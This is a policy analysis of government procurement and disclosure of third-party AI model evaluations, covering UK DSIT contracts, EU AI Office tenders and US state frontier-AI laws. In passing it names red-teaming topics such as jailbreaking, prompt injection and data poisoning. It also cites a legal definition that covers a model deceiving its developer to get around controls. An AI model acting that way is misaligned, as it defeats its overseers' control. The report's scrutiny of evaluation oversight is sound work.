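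By the end of January 2024 DSIT had made at least nine direct awards of this kind, worth £2.97 million after later increases. The largest, for £1,054,475, went to Faculty for three months' research on subjects including jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and spear-phishing (sending deceptive messages to a chosen victim) (DSIT, 2024). Trail of Bits won a second contract, for £255,600, under DSIT's *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024). Gray Swan, an AI security firm, was to work on safeguards and measure offensive cyber capabilities from 29 January to 25 March for £128,770 (DSIT, 2024).

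Two of the nine contracts concerned biology. FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, won a £235,084 contract to test what a model can do with the help of software tools, according to Find a Tender. The other contract went to Ginkgo Bioworks, a listed biotechnology company, for £289,800, according to DSIT's *Automated Benchmarking and Red Line Knowledge Identification (Bio)* (2024). Automated benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can score.

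Eight of the nine awards on Find a Tender are justified on the same grounds, that only the named supplier can provide the services "owing to technical reasons". No notice adds more than the claim that Trail of Bits has "a unique capability". Later purchases cast some doubt on these claims. In January 2024 Ginkgo was supposedly the only firm that could supply the biology benchmarks. Less than six months later, DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) announced the result of a competition for a suite of automated chemistry and biology benchmarks. Four firms had bid, and Deloitte won the £400,000 contract. The market may have grown in between, or the January contract may have needed something unusual, but the notices don't include enough information to tell.

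### Two contracts that grew by half

Turing Innovations, the commercial arm of the Alan Turing Institute, won one of the few contracts that DSIT explicitly called red-teaming. The contract was for human experts to help test the security of AI models, and DSIT (2024) raised its value from £107,166.82 to £160,750.23. Pattern Labs, an American firm, had a contract for cyber evaluation, advice and analysis of safeguards, which DSIT (2024) raised from £195,434 to £293,151. Both increases are exactly 50%.

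That was also the legal limit for some changes. The Public Contracts Regulations 2015, which governed British purchases at the time, let a buyer add necessary services to a contract, or respond to events it could not have foreseen, without a new competition. Each change could raise the price by up to half of the original value. The limit did not clearly apply to DSIT's Turing contract, because it began below the threshold for the main rules.

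The notices don't include the reason either contract grew or the rule DSIT relied on. An increase that stops exactly at the limit could mean that DSIT bought as much extra work as the rules allow. It could equally well mean that a firm charging the same amount each week had its contract extended from eight weeks to 12, which would also add exactly half. The final Pattern Labs contract ran for 12 weeks, from 1 February to 25 April, but DSIT replaced the original end date when it edited the notice, so nobody can check from the public record whether the contract was originally for eight weeks.

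Signature Science's contract for chemistry benchmarks rose by 8%, from £137,900 to £148,897.17, according to Contracts Finder (2024). DSIT (2024) raised a University of Birmingham contract by 43%, from £16,557 to £23,652.87. The university was studying whether AI tools for biological design could help people evade the screening of DNA orders.

DSIT published more information after some of these changes. When the Turing and Signature Science contracts passed the threshold for Find a Tender, officials posted new notices there "for transparency", and the title of DSIT's *Automated benchmarking and red line knowledge identification (Chem)* (2024) mentions the change. For Pattern Labs, officials edited the entry on Contracts Finder, but the award notice on Find a Tender, DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024), still has the original price.

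### Where the two websites disagree

DSIT posted many of these awards on both Find a Tender and Contracts Finder. The Find a Tender notice, *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*, lists Turing Innovations as a small or medium-sized firm, but the Contracts Finder entry does not. The entries for Pattern Labs, Faculty and Ginkgo differ in the same way. A measure of how much of this work goes to small and medium-sized firms would therefore include all four if it used Find a Tender and none of them if it used Contracts Finder.

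The contract dates on record are also unreliable. Find a Tender lists 16 January 2024 as the day DSIT concluded the Faculty contract, but Contracts Finder lists 11 January as the day work started. The listed start date also precedes the conclusion date by 13 days for Ginkgo and eight days for Pattern Labs. In all three cases the conclusion date is the day DSIT published the notice, which suggests that whoever filled in the form entered that day's date. Contracts Finder lists 1 January, a public holiday, as the award date for Faculty, Ginkgo and the University of Birmingham.

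Some notices contain errors that would cause a search to miss them. The Find a Tender notices for Faculty and Ginkgo name the buyer as the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which the government had abolished almost a year earlier. The Faculty notice is titled "1054475", the contract's price in pounds, and the FutureHouse notice is titled "235084". The Contracts Finder entry for the Turing contract had the wrong supplier and company number until officials corrected it on 8 April 2024, two months after the work began.

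### Competitions since mid-2024

From the summer of 2024 DSIT mostly held small competitions through the Crown Commercial Service's AI purchasing system. The notices for these contracts tend to describe the work better. Pattern Labs started two contracts on 17 September 2024. One, worth £459,000, was for a plan for a comprehensive set of cyber evaluations, the evaluations themselves and advice on using them (DSIT (2024)). The other, worth £459,875, was for new attacks on AI models and ways to block them. It ran for six months with an option for three more, and required the firm's team to meet one of the institute's researchers every week (DSIT (2024)).

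The news site PublicTechnology read the text of the second contract, which includes many details missing from the notice. In the first month, Pattern Labs had to agree a plan for finding attacks. The likely methods included prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in what a model reads, and poisoning the data used to train it. The target models were to include those behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The attacks had to resemble those "likely to be seen in the real world", which gives the institute a loose standard for rejecting weak work.

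Gray Swan also won a second contract, worth £440,000. The firm was to build capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden item, and to measure how easily attackers can get around the safeguards of AI agents. DSIT (2024) attached a redacted contract to its entry for the award. The entry gives the award date as 28 August, although DSIT published it on 8 August and the work had begun on 28 June. It also spells the firm's name "Grey Swan".

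Two purchases of cyber ranges, which are realistic simulated networks that a model tries to attack, show why a price is hard to judge without staffing figures. Hack The Box had six months and £590,500 to build ranges that imitate critical infrastructure (DSIT, 2025). SpecOps had seven weeks and £999,600 to build ranges that imitate company networks, and DSIT (2025) announced that contract eight weeks after it ended. The lists of deliverables are almost identical, but SpecOps' price per week is about six times as high. SpecOps may have supplied more ranges or more people, so a reader of the notices cannot tell whether either price was good value.

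Those two lists do include requirements that help in judging quality. Each supplier had to provide a working solution to every task, an automated grader, and results from human testers with an estimate of the expertise needed. If a model fails a task, the working solution shows the institute that the task was possible. The suppliers were also not allowed to try the tasks on any AI model that keeps logs, presumably to keep the answers from leaking. The institute can check all this without knowing how many hours a supplier worked.

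Rethink Priorities UK, part of a non-profit research organisation, won one of the two largest contracts in July 2025, worth £5 million, to supply research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) lists 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms, scored 70% on quality, 20% on price and 10% on social value. It also lists an initial estimate of £2.5 million, half the final value, but no reason for the difference. The form has no suitable option for orders through the purchasing system, so officials ticked "without prior publication of a call for competition". A count of uncompetitive awards based on that box would therefore include this contract, even though it had the most bidders.

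The second £5 million contract went to Prolific, which recruits people for online research. Find a Tender lists about 20 planned human uplift studies, which measure how much an AI model helps people with a task, with an average of 200 participants for about four hours each. It also lists 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people, most with about 1,000 participants for between 10 and 90 minutes each. That comes to roughly 19,000 to 76,000 hours, or £66 to £259 an hour if DSIT spends the full amount. No other notice comes as close to giving a figure for hours, but this one covers the test subjects' time, not the evaluators'.

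Both contracts are probably worth more than £5 million including tax, but DSIT awarded them under the older purchasing system, so it does not have to publish their texts or performance indicators.

In February 2025 Deloitte won another contract, for £950,000, to write questions and grading guides in chemistry and biology and to provide experts as a human comparison. Three firms had bid. DSIT's notice, *AISI ChemBio* (2025), is unusual in mentioning subcontracting. Deloitte expected to subcontract 9% of the work, about £85,500, for "Wet Lab Studies", meaning experiments with real biological or chemical materials, but the notice does not name the laboratory. The earlier invitation to bid listed only an extract of the deliverables and referred firms to the department's bidding website for the rest, according to DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*.

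DSIT also directly bought a laboratory experiment for £210,280.96, in which Imperial College Projects was to run a randomised trial of whether AI models make synthetic biology accessible to non-experts (DSIT, *Human Uplift Studies*). DSIT (2026) lists the RAND Europe study of critical infrastructure at £348,959, with an end date of 6 July, one day later than the date on the order form.

In October 2025 DSIT also awarded £63,542.92 directly to SaferAI, a French organisation, to review how the institute assesses risk. The only justification in the Find a Tender notice is "absence of competition for technical reason". The notice uses a form from the rules that the Procurement Act replaced in February 2025, so either the purchase began before then or officials used the wrong form.

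### The evaluation fund and the grants

In October 2024 DSIT hired the firm Smarter Society for £2.3 million to administer a fund for outside evaluations. The institute wanted to "massively increase the number of evaluations" it could run, including tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. DSIT (2025) published the notice on 9 October 2025, 353 days after the award and more than six months after the contract ended on 31 March.

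The notice does not name anyone who received money from the fund. It also does not make clear whether the £2.3 million is the fund or Smarter Society's fee, though that would be a very large fee for five months' administration. If the firm paid the evaluators itself, DSIT's monthly list of payments would show only Smarter Society.

A week earlier, DSIT had published another late notice, for a £545,000 contract under which Rethink Priorities built capture-the-flag evaluations. The notice appeared 303 days after the award and two days after the contract's end date. DSIT (2025) filed the contract under "Surveillance system" and misspelled the supplier's name as "Rethinks Priorities". DSIT may have published the two notices as part of clearing a backlog.

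The institute also awards grants. DSIT (2025) announced a Challenge Fund that would give researchers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on safe and secure AI. The Contracts Finder entry does not name the recipients. A grant is not a purchase, so the rules on award notices do not require DSIT to add the names later, and readers have to look for them elsewhere.

### What the award notices contain

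The table covers only the award notices for 13 of the 25 contracts. Some notices have a contract attached, usually with redactions. "Summary" means a general description of the work, and "list" means specific things the supplier had to provide.

| Supplier | Value | Dates | Route | Changes | Deliverables | Subcontractors | Staff | Day rates | Conflicts of interest | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
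| Trail of Bits (2023) | £406,100 | Signing only | Direct award | None recorded | Summary | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Faculty (January 2024) | £1,054,475 | Present | Direct award | None recorded | Summary | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Turing Innovations (2024) | £107,166.82, then £160,750.23 | Present | Direct award | Time and value | Summary | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
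| Pattern Labs (February 2024) | £195,434, then £293,151 | Present | Direct award | Time and value | Summary | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Pattern Labs (September 2024, attacks) | £459,875 | Present | Call-off | None recorded | List | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Smarter Society (2024) | £2,300,000 | Present | Call-off | None recorded | Summary | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
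| Faculty (November 2024) | £298,630 | Present | Call-off | None recorded | Summary | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Deloitte (2025) | £950,000 | Signing only | Open competition | None recorded | List | Share, no name | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| SpecOps (2025) | £999,600 | Present | Call-off | None recorded | List | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Rethink Priorities UK (2025) | £5,000,000 | Signing only | Call-off | None recorded | Summary | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
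| Prolific (2025) | £5,000,000 | Signing only | Call-off | None recorded | List | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| SaferAI (2025) | £63,542.92 | Signing only | Direct award | None recorded | Summary | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| RAND Europe (2026) | £348,959 | Present | Call-off | None recorded | Summary | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Even completed fields can be unreliable. DSIT posted the November 2024 Faculty award, for the safeguards survey whose order form is described earlier, twice on the same day. *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (DSIT, 2024) lists a value range of up to £900,000, while the other entry (Contracts Finder, 2024) lists one of up to £600,000. "None recorded" is also weak evidence that a contract was not changed, because officials may have changed it without updating the notice.

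DSIT's lists of payments above £25,000 could be used to check the contract values, since they would show whether Pattern Labs received nearer £195,000 or £293,000. The lists would not distinguish between the two concurrent Pattern Labs contracts unless the entries included contract numbers. The University of Birmingham's contract, at £23,652.87, may have been too small to appear.

The institute may eventually buy more of its evaluations under the new rules. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* announced a plan for a framework agreement with several suppliers under the Procurement Act. Those purchases might leave records like the ones for a 2026 contract for security and programme support inside the institute. For that contract, DSIT (2026) published a transparency notice on 16 June, an award notice on 22 June and a contract details notice on 6 July.

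### The European Commission's six lots

The European Commission's AI Office supervises the most capable general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These can include members of a scientific panel, who must publicly declare their interests. The Commission has also sought help through an ordinary tender worth €9.08 million, in six lots. DSIT's contract with Rethink Priorities alone is worth more than half that amount.

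FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the first lot, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists two partners: SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which had reviewed the British institute's methods a few months before. The subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. Over three years the group is to model how someone could misuse AI, build evaluations, red-team models and brief the Commission on new developments. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the fourth lot, which covers harmful manipulation.

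The winners describe their arrangements slightly differently. SecureBio (2026) calls GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp members of the consortium, while FAR.AI calls them subcontractors. This could matter in a contract, since members of a winning group usually answer to the buyer and subcontractors answer to the firm that hired them. SecureBio gives more detail about the work, saying it will supply existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones where there are gaps, and compare models' scores with those of human experts.

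Another lot covers sociotechnical risks, the harms that arise from how people and institutions use AI. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford among its collaborators. The project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028 and includes evaluations "as required", so the Commission may not yet know how many it will buy.

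These announcements show more about who does the work than most of DSIT's notices do, because organisations like to name their partners. They omit the price of each lot, the number of staff and the results of any conflict-of-interest checks. An award notice in the standard EU format would add the price and perhaps the share each winner expects to subcontract.

The field is small enough that conflicts of interest are a practical concern. Technopolis helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose models and will now design a toolkit for judging compliance. SaferAI has worked for both the British and the European buyer. Neither fact implies bias, and experience from one job may well improve the next. But details of the Commission's checks on these firms would be more useful to the public than the names alone, especially if an evaluator also works for a company whose models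 it tests.

### The American centre

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models. SecureBio describes its European work as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the American centre. It gives no price, date or contract number. If the American award was a federal contract, the federal procurement database should list its value and dates. A researcher would probably have to search by the supplier's name, because a service code for research or computing would not identify the purchase as an AI evaluation.

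The centre also tests models under agreements with their developers. It announced such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. If an agreement involves no payment, it won't appear in a spending database. A count based on federal contracts would therefore understate the government's evaluation work, and it would omit the terms on which officials got access to the models.

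### What DSIT may hold that the public record lacks

DSIT almost certainly holds some of the information missing from the British notices. Pattern Labs had to hand over its attack code, its data and its plan for finding attacks, and the builders of the cyber ranges had to supply solutions and human test results. DSIT has good reason to keep this material private, since publishing a solution would spoil the test and a working attack could help criminals. Neither concern applies to whether DSIT accepted the work, whether the supplier delivered on time or whether officials asked for corrections, but the notices omit these facts too.

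DSIT also knows much more about prices. It has the cost breakdown that RAND Europe's order form lists as confidential, and the daily rates that officials removed from the Capgemini contract. For orders awarded by competition, it may have several firms' prices for the same job. The 18 bids for the Rethink Priorities contract would help anyone, including other departments, who wanted to know what AI evaluation costs.

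It is less certain whether DSIT knows who did the work. Deloitte presumably told officials which laboratory would do its experiments, and the institute must have received evaluations from the people whom Smarter Society's fund paid. DSIT may therefore have the names, but they could be in an intermediary's files instead. The 2015 regulations required buyers to take appropriate measures on conflicts of interest, but the award notice had no place to report the outcome. According to the Find a Tender notice for the Centre for AI Measurement, which follows the newer rules, officials prepared a conflicts assessment. For the earlier contracts, there may be only a form that each bidder signed.

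There may be no record anywhere in government of the hours Pattern Labs worked. A researcher who met the team every week would have had a fair idea of how hard it was working, perhaps a better one than a timesheet could give, but that knowledge is lost when the researcher leaves. The invoices may not show hours either, and a parliamentary committee that asked DSIT for the hours might learn that the department had never collected them.

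## What governments are told about evaluators hired by AI companies

DSIT could ask Pattern Labs for its hours because DSIT was the customer. But developers, the companies that build AI models, arrange most outside tests of the most advanced models. As the customer, the developer chooses the firm, sets the fee, decides what the firm may see and receives the results. A regulator learns only what the law requires the developer to disclose or what the developer and the evaluator choose to publish.

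Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The laws address catastrophic risk, the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage.

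### One line in California and New York

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. By the time a large developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially changed version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report on its website. According to the unofficial copy of the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

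The act does not define "extent". Suppose a developer hires two firms, one with ten people who have six weeks and full access to the model, the other with one person who has three days with the public version. The sentence "Two outside firms tested the model for catastrophic risks" would describe the work of both and probably satisfy the act, but it leaves out who the firms were, what they charged and what they could see. The developer also writes the summary of the results, and the act gives evaluators no right to see it first or to add a comment if they find it too favorable.

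A large developer must also publish a general safety framework that describes, among other things, how it approaches "using third parties" to assess risks, but the act does not require it to use any. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required a yearly outside audit starting in 2030. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, that date gave the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. Legislators removed the audit requirement before they passed the bill.

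Giving a model to an outsider for evaluation does not count as releasing it, so evaluators may work on a model for months before the developer has to publish a transparency report on it. If the developer only uses the model internally, it never has to publish one, but it does send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The act does not require these summaries to mention evaluators, and it exempts them from the state's public records law.

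Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, the state may only be able to act in fairly egregious cases. The group wants stricter rules, but its point is hard to rebut when it comes to evaluators. The act bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a vague sentence about two outside firms is not false. An official would need a reason to suspect something before asking for more, and the report is unlikely to provide one.

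New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same words about evaluators (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). It also requires each large developer to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. The statement has no field for evaluators, so New York may not know who tested a developer's models.

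The office could change this without a new law. The act lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements "to facilitate safety and transparency", and requiring the transparency report to include evaluators' names and terms seems to fit. But the legislature has already rejected a stronger requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the bill originally required large developers to retain outside auditors, and that an amendment removed this.

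### The audit in Illinois

Illinois kept the audit requirement in its law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 with the support of both OpenAI and Anthropic. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the law's main section, which covers its safety framework and transparency reports.

Unlike an evaluator, who tests the model, an auditor of this kind checks whether the developer did what it promised and what the law requires. If the developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every model for cyber risks, the auditor should ask for evidence that they did. The best evidence would be the experts' contracts and reports, and the auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job. So the Illinois audit could be the first routine occasion on which someone other than the two parties reads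 an evaluator's contract, although no provision requires the auditor to describe the contract.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is more demanding about the auditor. The audit report must name the people who worked on it, disclose any conflicts of interest they have, and describe the firm's procedures for managing conflicts, the audit method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

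The list of people is useful evidence of who did the work, but the report does not have to include their hours, so a senior specialist who spent an afternoon on the audit can appear alongside a junior who spent two months on it. The description of the information reviewed may also be thin, because the developer can make the auditor work on its premises and can restrict copying and even note-taking. Those restrictions protect trade secrets but make it harder for the auditor to show later what it saw.

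Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Where it can, it must describe what it removed and why. Auditors' names do not obviously fall under these grounds, so the copies published in Illinois may include a detail that DSIT routinely removed from its own contracts.

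It is unclear whether the state can read the whole report. The law gives officials access on request "with redactions", but it also exempts unredacted audit reports they hold from freedom of information requests, which suggests its drafters expected officials to have some. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is in use plus five years, so the full text will exist if a court orders its release.

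The information will also arrive late. The law sets no deadline for finishing an audit. If evaluators test a model in February 2028 and the audit covering that year runs from January to June 2029, the state would receive the report in July, 17 months after the test. That is soon enough to correct the developer's practices, but the developer will probably have replaced the model by then.

Nobody yet knows who will audit AI developers under the Illinois law. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that no existing profession fits the law's description of an auditor. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience of employing or contracting people with expertise in frontier safety. Accountancy firms already work to these standards and could hire safety experts, while specialist evaluators would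 have to learn auditing. If the specialists take the work, some of them will audit developers that also pay them for tests.

### California's register of auditors

On 9 September 2026, California approved two more acts on the subject. They regulate the firms that check AI systems rather than the developers that hire them.

AB 1405 sets up a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency. Firms must give their name, contact details, any accreditations, the California laws under which they conduct audits, a description of up to 500 words and their standard procedure, from which they can remove trade secrets. The text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) does not require them to disclose their clients, fees or number of staff.

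A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs to comply with state law. That definition covers an accountant's check of whether a developer followed SB 53. It does not clearly cover a red-teamer's attempt to get a model to help with a cyberattack, because that work examines the model rather than the company's controls. Many firms that test frontier models could therefore stay off the register unless they also sell compliance audits.

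The register has good rules on what auditors must report, but the reports go to the companies that pay for them rather than to the state. A registered auditor must write down the scope of its work, the results with supporting evidence, and the limitations, including "material gaps" in the access it had. This is close to what a regulator would want to know about an evaluation, but the state has no automatic right to a copy and may ask for information only after somebody has accused the auditor of a violation. The auditor must keep its documentation for ten years, so an investigator could review it.

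AB 1405 also has the most detailed independence rules of any of these laws. An auditor may not assess its own work for the same client, or assign to the audit anyone who held a position of responsibility in the audited area at that client in the previous 12 months. Legislators weakened one rule. An earlier draft banned auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final act bans them only from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit.

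SB 813, the companion act, creates a voluntary designation for "independent verification organizations". By the start of 2028 the same agency must publish the criteria, which require an organisation to show that it can assess the risks of an AI system and choose sound methods for doing so. This work is closer to what evaluators do. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a designated organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, if the payment does not depend on the result. Every year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence.

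The act states that no developer has to hire such an organisation. However, an audit under a recognised standard can count as evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, though it does not settle the case, and this gives developers some reason to choose a designated evaluator. The first yearly report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation, so if the agency takes all the time it has, the legislature will not see a report before 2029.

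The table shows what each law requires. SB 53 and the RAISE Act share a column because their wording on evaluators is the same.

| | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Illinois audit | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the information | The public | The public and the state, with redactions | The public (register); the client (audit report) | The agency and the legislature |
| Identity | Names not required | Personnel and lead auditor | Firm's name | Applicant's qualifications |
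| Payment | Not required | Amount not required; may not depend on result | Not required | Amount not required; may not depend on result |
| Staffing | Not required | Names without hours | Not required | Evidence of expertise |
| Access given | Not required | Kind of information reviewed | Gaps in access, to the client only | Not required |
| Conflicts of interest | Not required | Personnel's conflicts and firm's procedures | Rules, but no yearly disclosure | Relevant changes in funding and governance |
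| Findings | Developer's summary | Findings on compliance | To the client only | Not required |
| Start | January 2026; January 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Probably 2029 |

No column contains the fee or the hours worked. DSIT's award notices omit the hours too, but they do give the price.

### Reports to Brussels and Washington

California's transparency reports are public, while the EU's AI Act requires similar disclosures directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Public reports let outsiders compare developers, but developers write them knowing that competitors and attackers will read them. Confidential reports can contain more information, but only the regulator can check whether they do.

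The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models may pose systemic risks send the AI Office a report on each model. They are normally supposed to have independent outside evaluators test the model, and to explain in the report how they chose them. A signatory that used none must justify that, for instance by showing that it searched and found nobody qualified. Signatories must also supply any reports the evaluators have written, as far as confidentiality allows. Under these rules, the AI Office should learn more about who tested a model than California or New York will.

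In August 2026 the White House took OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others through a voluntary framework for evaluating AI models, then declined to publish it, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

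Federal officials may well know more than any state does. In June they effectively took two Anthropic models off the market through export controls, then worked with the company on its security before it could offer them again. A government with that much leverage can ask a developer to say who tested its models and on what terms. Keeping the tests secret might be justified, since a published test is easier to prepare for. It is harder to justify withholding the list of what developers must tell the government, and without that list Congress can't check whether it includes information about evaluators.

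### Who chooses and pays

Illinois and SB 813 both ban fees that depend on the result. The ban stops a developer from paying extra for a clean report, but it would also stop a designated organisation from receiving a bonus for finding a flaw, as in the earlier worked example. That leaves a fixed fee, which rewards careful work only if somebody can see how the evaluator did the job.

The developer's choice of evaluator can have the same effect as a bonus for a clean report. In the earlier example, careful testing cost £8,000 more than cursory testing and led to a reported flaw in 40% of cases instead of 15%. Suppose the developer always rehires an evaluator after a clean report but drops it 40% of the time after a reported flaw, and that the next contract would earn the evaluator a profit of £20,000. A careful evaluator is 25 percentage points more likely to report a flaw, and so 10 points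 more likely to lose the client, which costs it £2,000 on average. Cursory testing now gains the evaluator £10,000 instead of £8,000, even though no payment depends on the result.

A regulator could detect this pattern if it knew which evaluators each developer had used over several years and which it had stopped using. None of the American laws requires a developer to disclose that it has changed evaluators. The yearly lists of personnel in Illinois will show when a developer changes its auditor, but only if an outsider compares the reports.

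A developer may drop an evaluator for innocent reasons, such as price or a lack of the right skills. Concern for its reputation may also keep an evaluator careful, but only if outsiders can learn which firm did which test, and SB 53 lets developers withhold that information.

### One firm with government and company clients

Pattern Labs, which renamed itself Irregular in 2025, held three of DSIT's contracts and also works for developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both credited it with tests in the safety documents they published for new models that year. DSIT was therefore paying the firm, under the September 2024 contract for new attacks on AI models, to find weaknesses in OpenAI's products within months of OpenAI using it as an evaluator.

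As with the firms that work for the European Commission, this is not evidence of bias. But a regulator who relies on such a firm's report would want to know how much of the firm's income comes from the developer whose model it is testing, and whether the same people work for both clients. The regulator would also need to know what the firm is allowed to pass on. If the firm finds a weakness in a developer's model under a confidentiality agreement, and a government has hired it to look for the same kind of weakness, its staff may know the answer but be unable to share it.

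The American laws would not reveal much of this. Illinois's ban on a "financial interest" clearly covers shares but may not cover a large contract for other work. AB 1405 stops an auditor from assessing what it built for the same client, but a firm could still build a test for a government and then use it to audit a developer. SB 813 comes closest with its yearly report on changes in funding, but that covers only firms that want the title, and the changes mean little to a reader who has not seen the original application.

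### When a test goes wrong

An outside test can cause harm, for example if a setup mistake lets it affect computers that were not supposed to be part of it. The evaluator may be the first to notice. In all three states, only the developer must report a "critical safety incident", and the deadline runs from when the developer finds out.

Suppose an evaluator discovers on 1 March that something has gone wrong in a test and tells the developer on 1 June. If the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, the developer has to report it in New York and Illinois within 72 hours, by 4 June, and in California within 15 days, by 16 June. California would then hear of it 107 days after the evaluator did, and nobody would have missed a deadline. (If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours, again counted from its own discovery.)

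Most such events would probably not qualify. The definition covers death or injury caused by a loss of control or by theft of a model's parameters, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, except in an evaluation designed to provoke this. A badly configured test that disrupted another company's systems for a day but hurt nobody would seem to fall outside the definition. The developer could then tell the state at any time or not at all.

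The evaluator could report to the state directly. All three laws require a channel for the public to report incidents, although officials must review developers' reports and only "may" review the others. A confidentiality agreement might still stop the evaluator from reporting. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but probably not an outside evaluator's employees, because its rules are written for the developer's own staff. For instance, the developer must post notices in its workplace and run an internal channel for complaints. Starting in 2029, AB 1405 will protect auditors' employees, but only when they report that the auditor has broken the rules, not when they report concerns about the developer.

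A state that receives a report may pass it on. California may share reports with its legislature, its governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments as recipients. If the same evaluator were testing the same model for the British institute, British officials would have to rely on the evaluator or the developer to tell them about the report. The public would learn least, because the reports are exempt from disclosure and the states will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

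## Reporting duties on public bodies and what they achieved

The American laws on AI developers are too new to have produced results, but duties on public bodies to report on the consultants they hire have been in place longer. France has the most detailed figures on consultants. Its spending on them fell very sharply, though reporting probably caused little of the fall. In New South Wales and Canada, auditors found that officials had published what was required but had not kept good enough records to support it.

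### France's yearly list of consultancy orders

In March 2022, during a presidential election campaign, a French Senate inquiry found that ministries' spending on consultants had more than doubled in Emmanuel Macron's first term, and put the 2021 total at €893.9 million, including IT consulting. Boursorama's *Affaire McKinsey, quatre ans après* (2026) reports that the inquiry singled out McKinsey, an American firm that the government had used heavily during the pandemic and that had paid no French corporation tax for at least ten years.

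The prime minister had already tightened the rules that January. Each ministry's top official became responsible for purchases of outside advice and had to check that nobody in the ministry could do the work. The government also told ministries to place 15% less in orders in 2022 than in 2021, and 35% less in 2023. A central unit gives an opinion on strategy and organisation orders above €500,000. By June 2024 it had received 53 cases, approved 30, opposed six and sent four back so that officials could do some or all of the work. The other 13 did not need an opinion. The unit therefore objected to a quarter of the 40 cases it judged. In Britain, by contrast, nearly every request under the old central control came too late to refuse, according to Catherine Little.

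Separately from these approvals, the French government must give Parliament a report on the previous two years with each budget bill. *Recours aux conseils extérieurs*, the report attached to the bill for 2025, quotes the law, which requires the report to include spending by ministry and budget programme, and a list of every consultancy job with its purpose, price, dates, supplier and the office that received it. The list must cover jobs of any value, including work that firms did for free as corporate giving.

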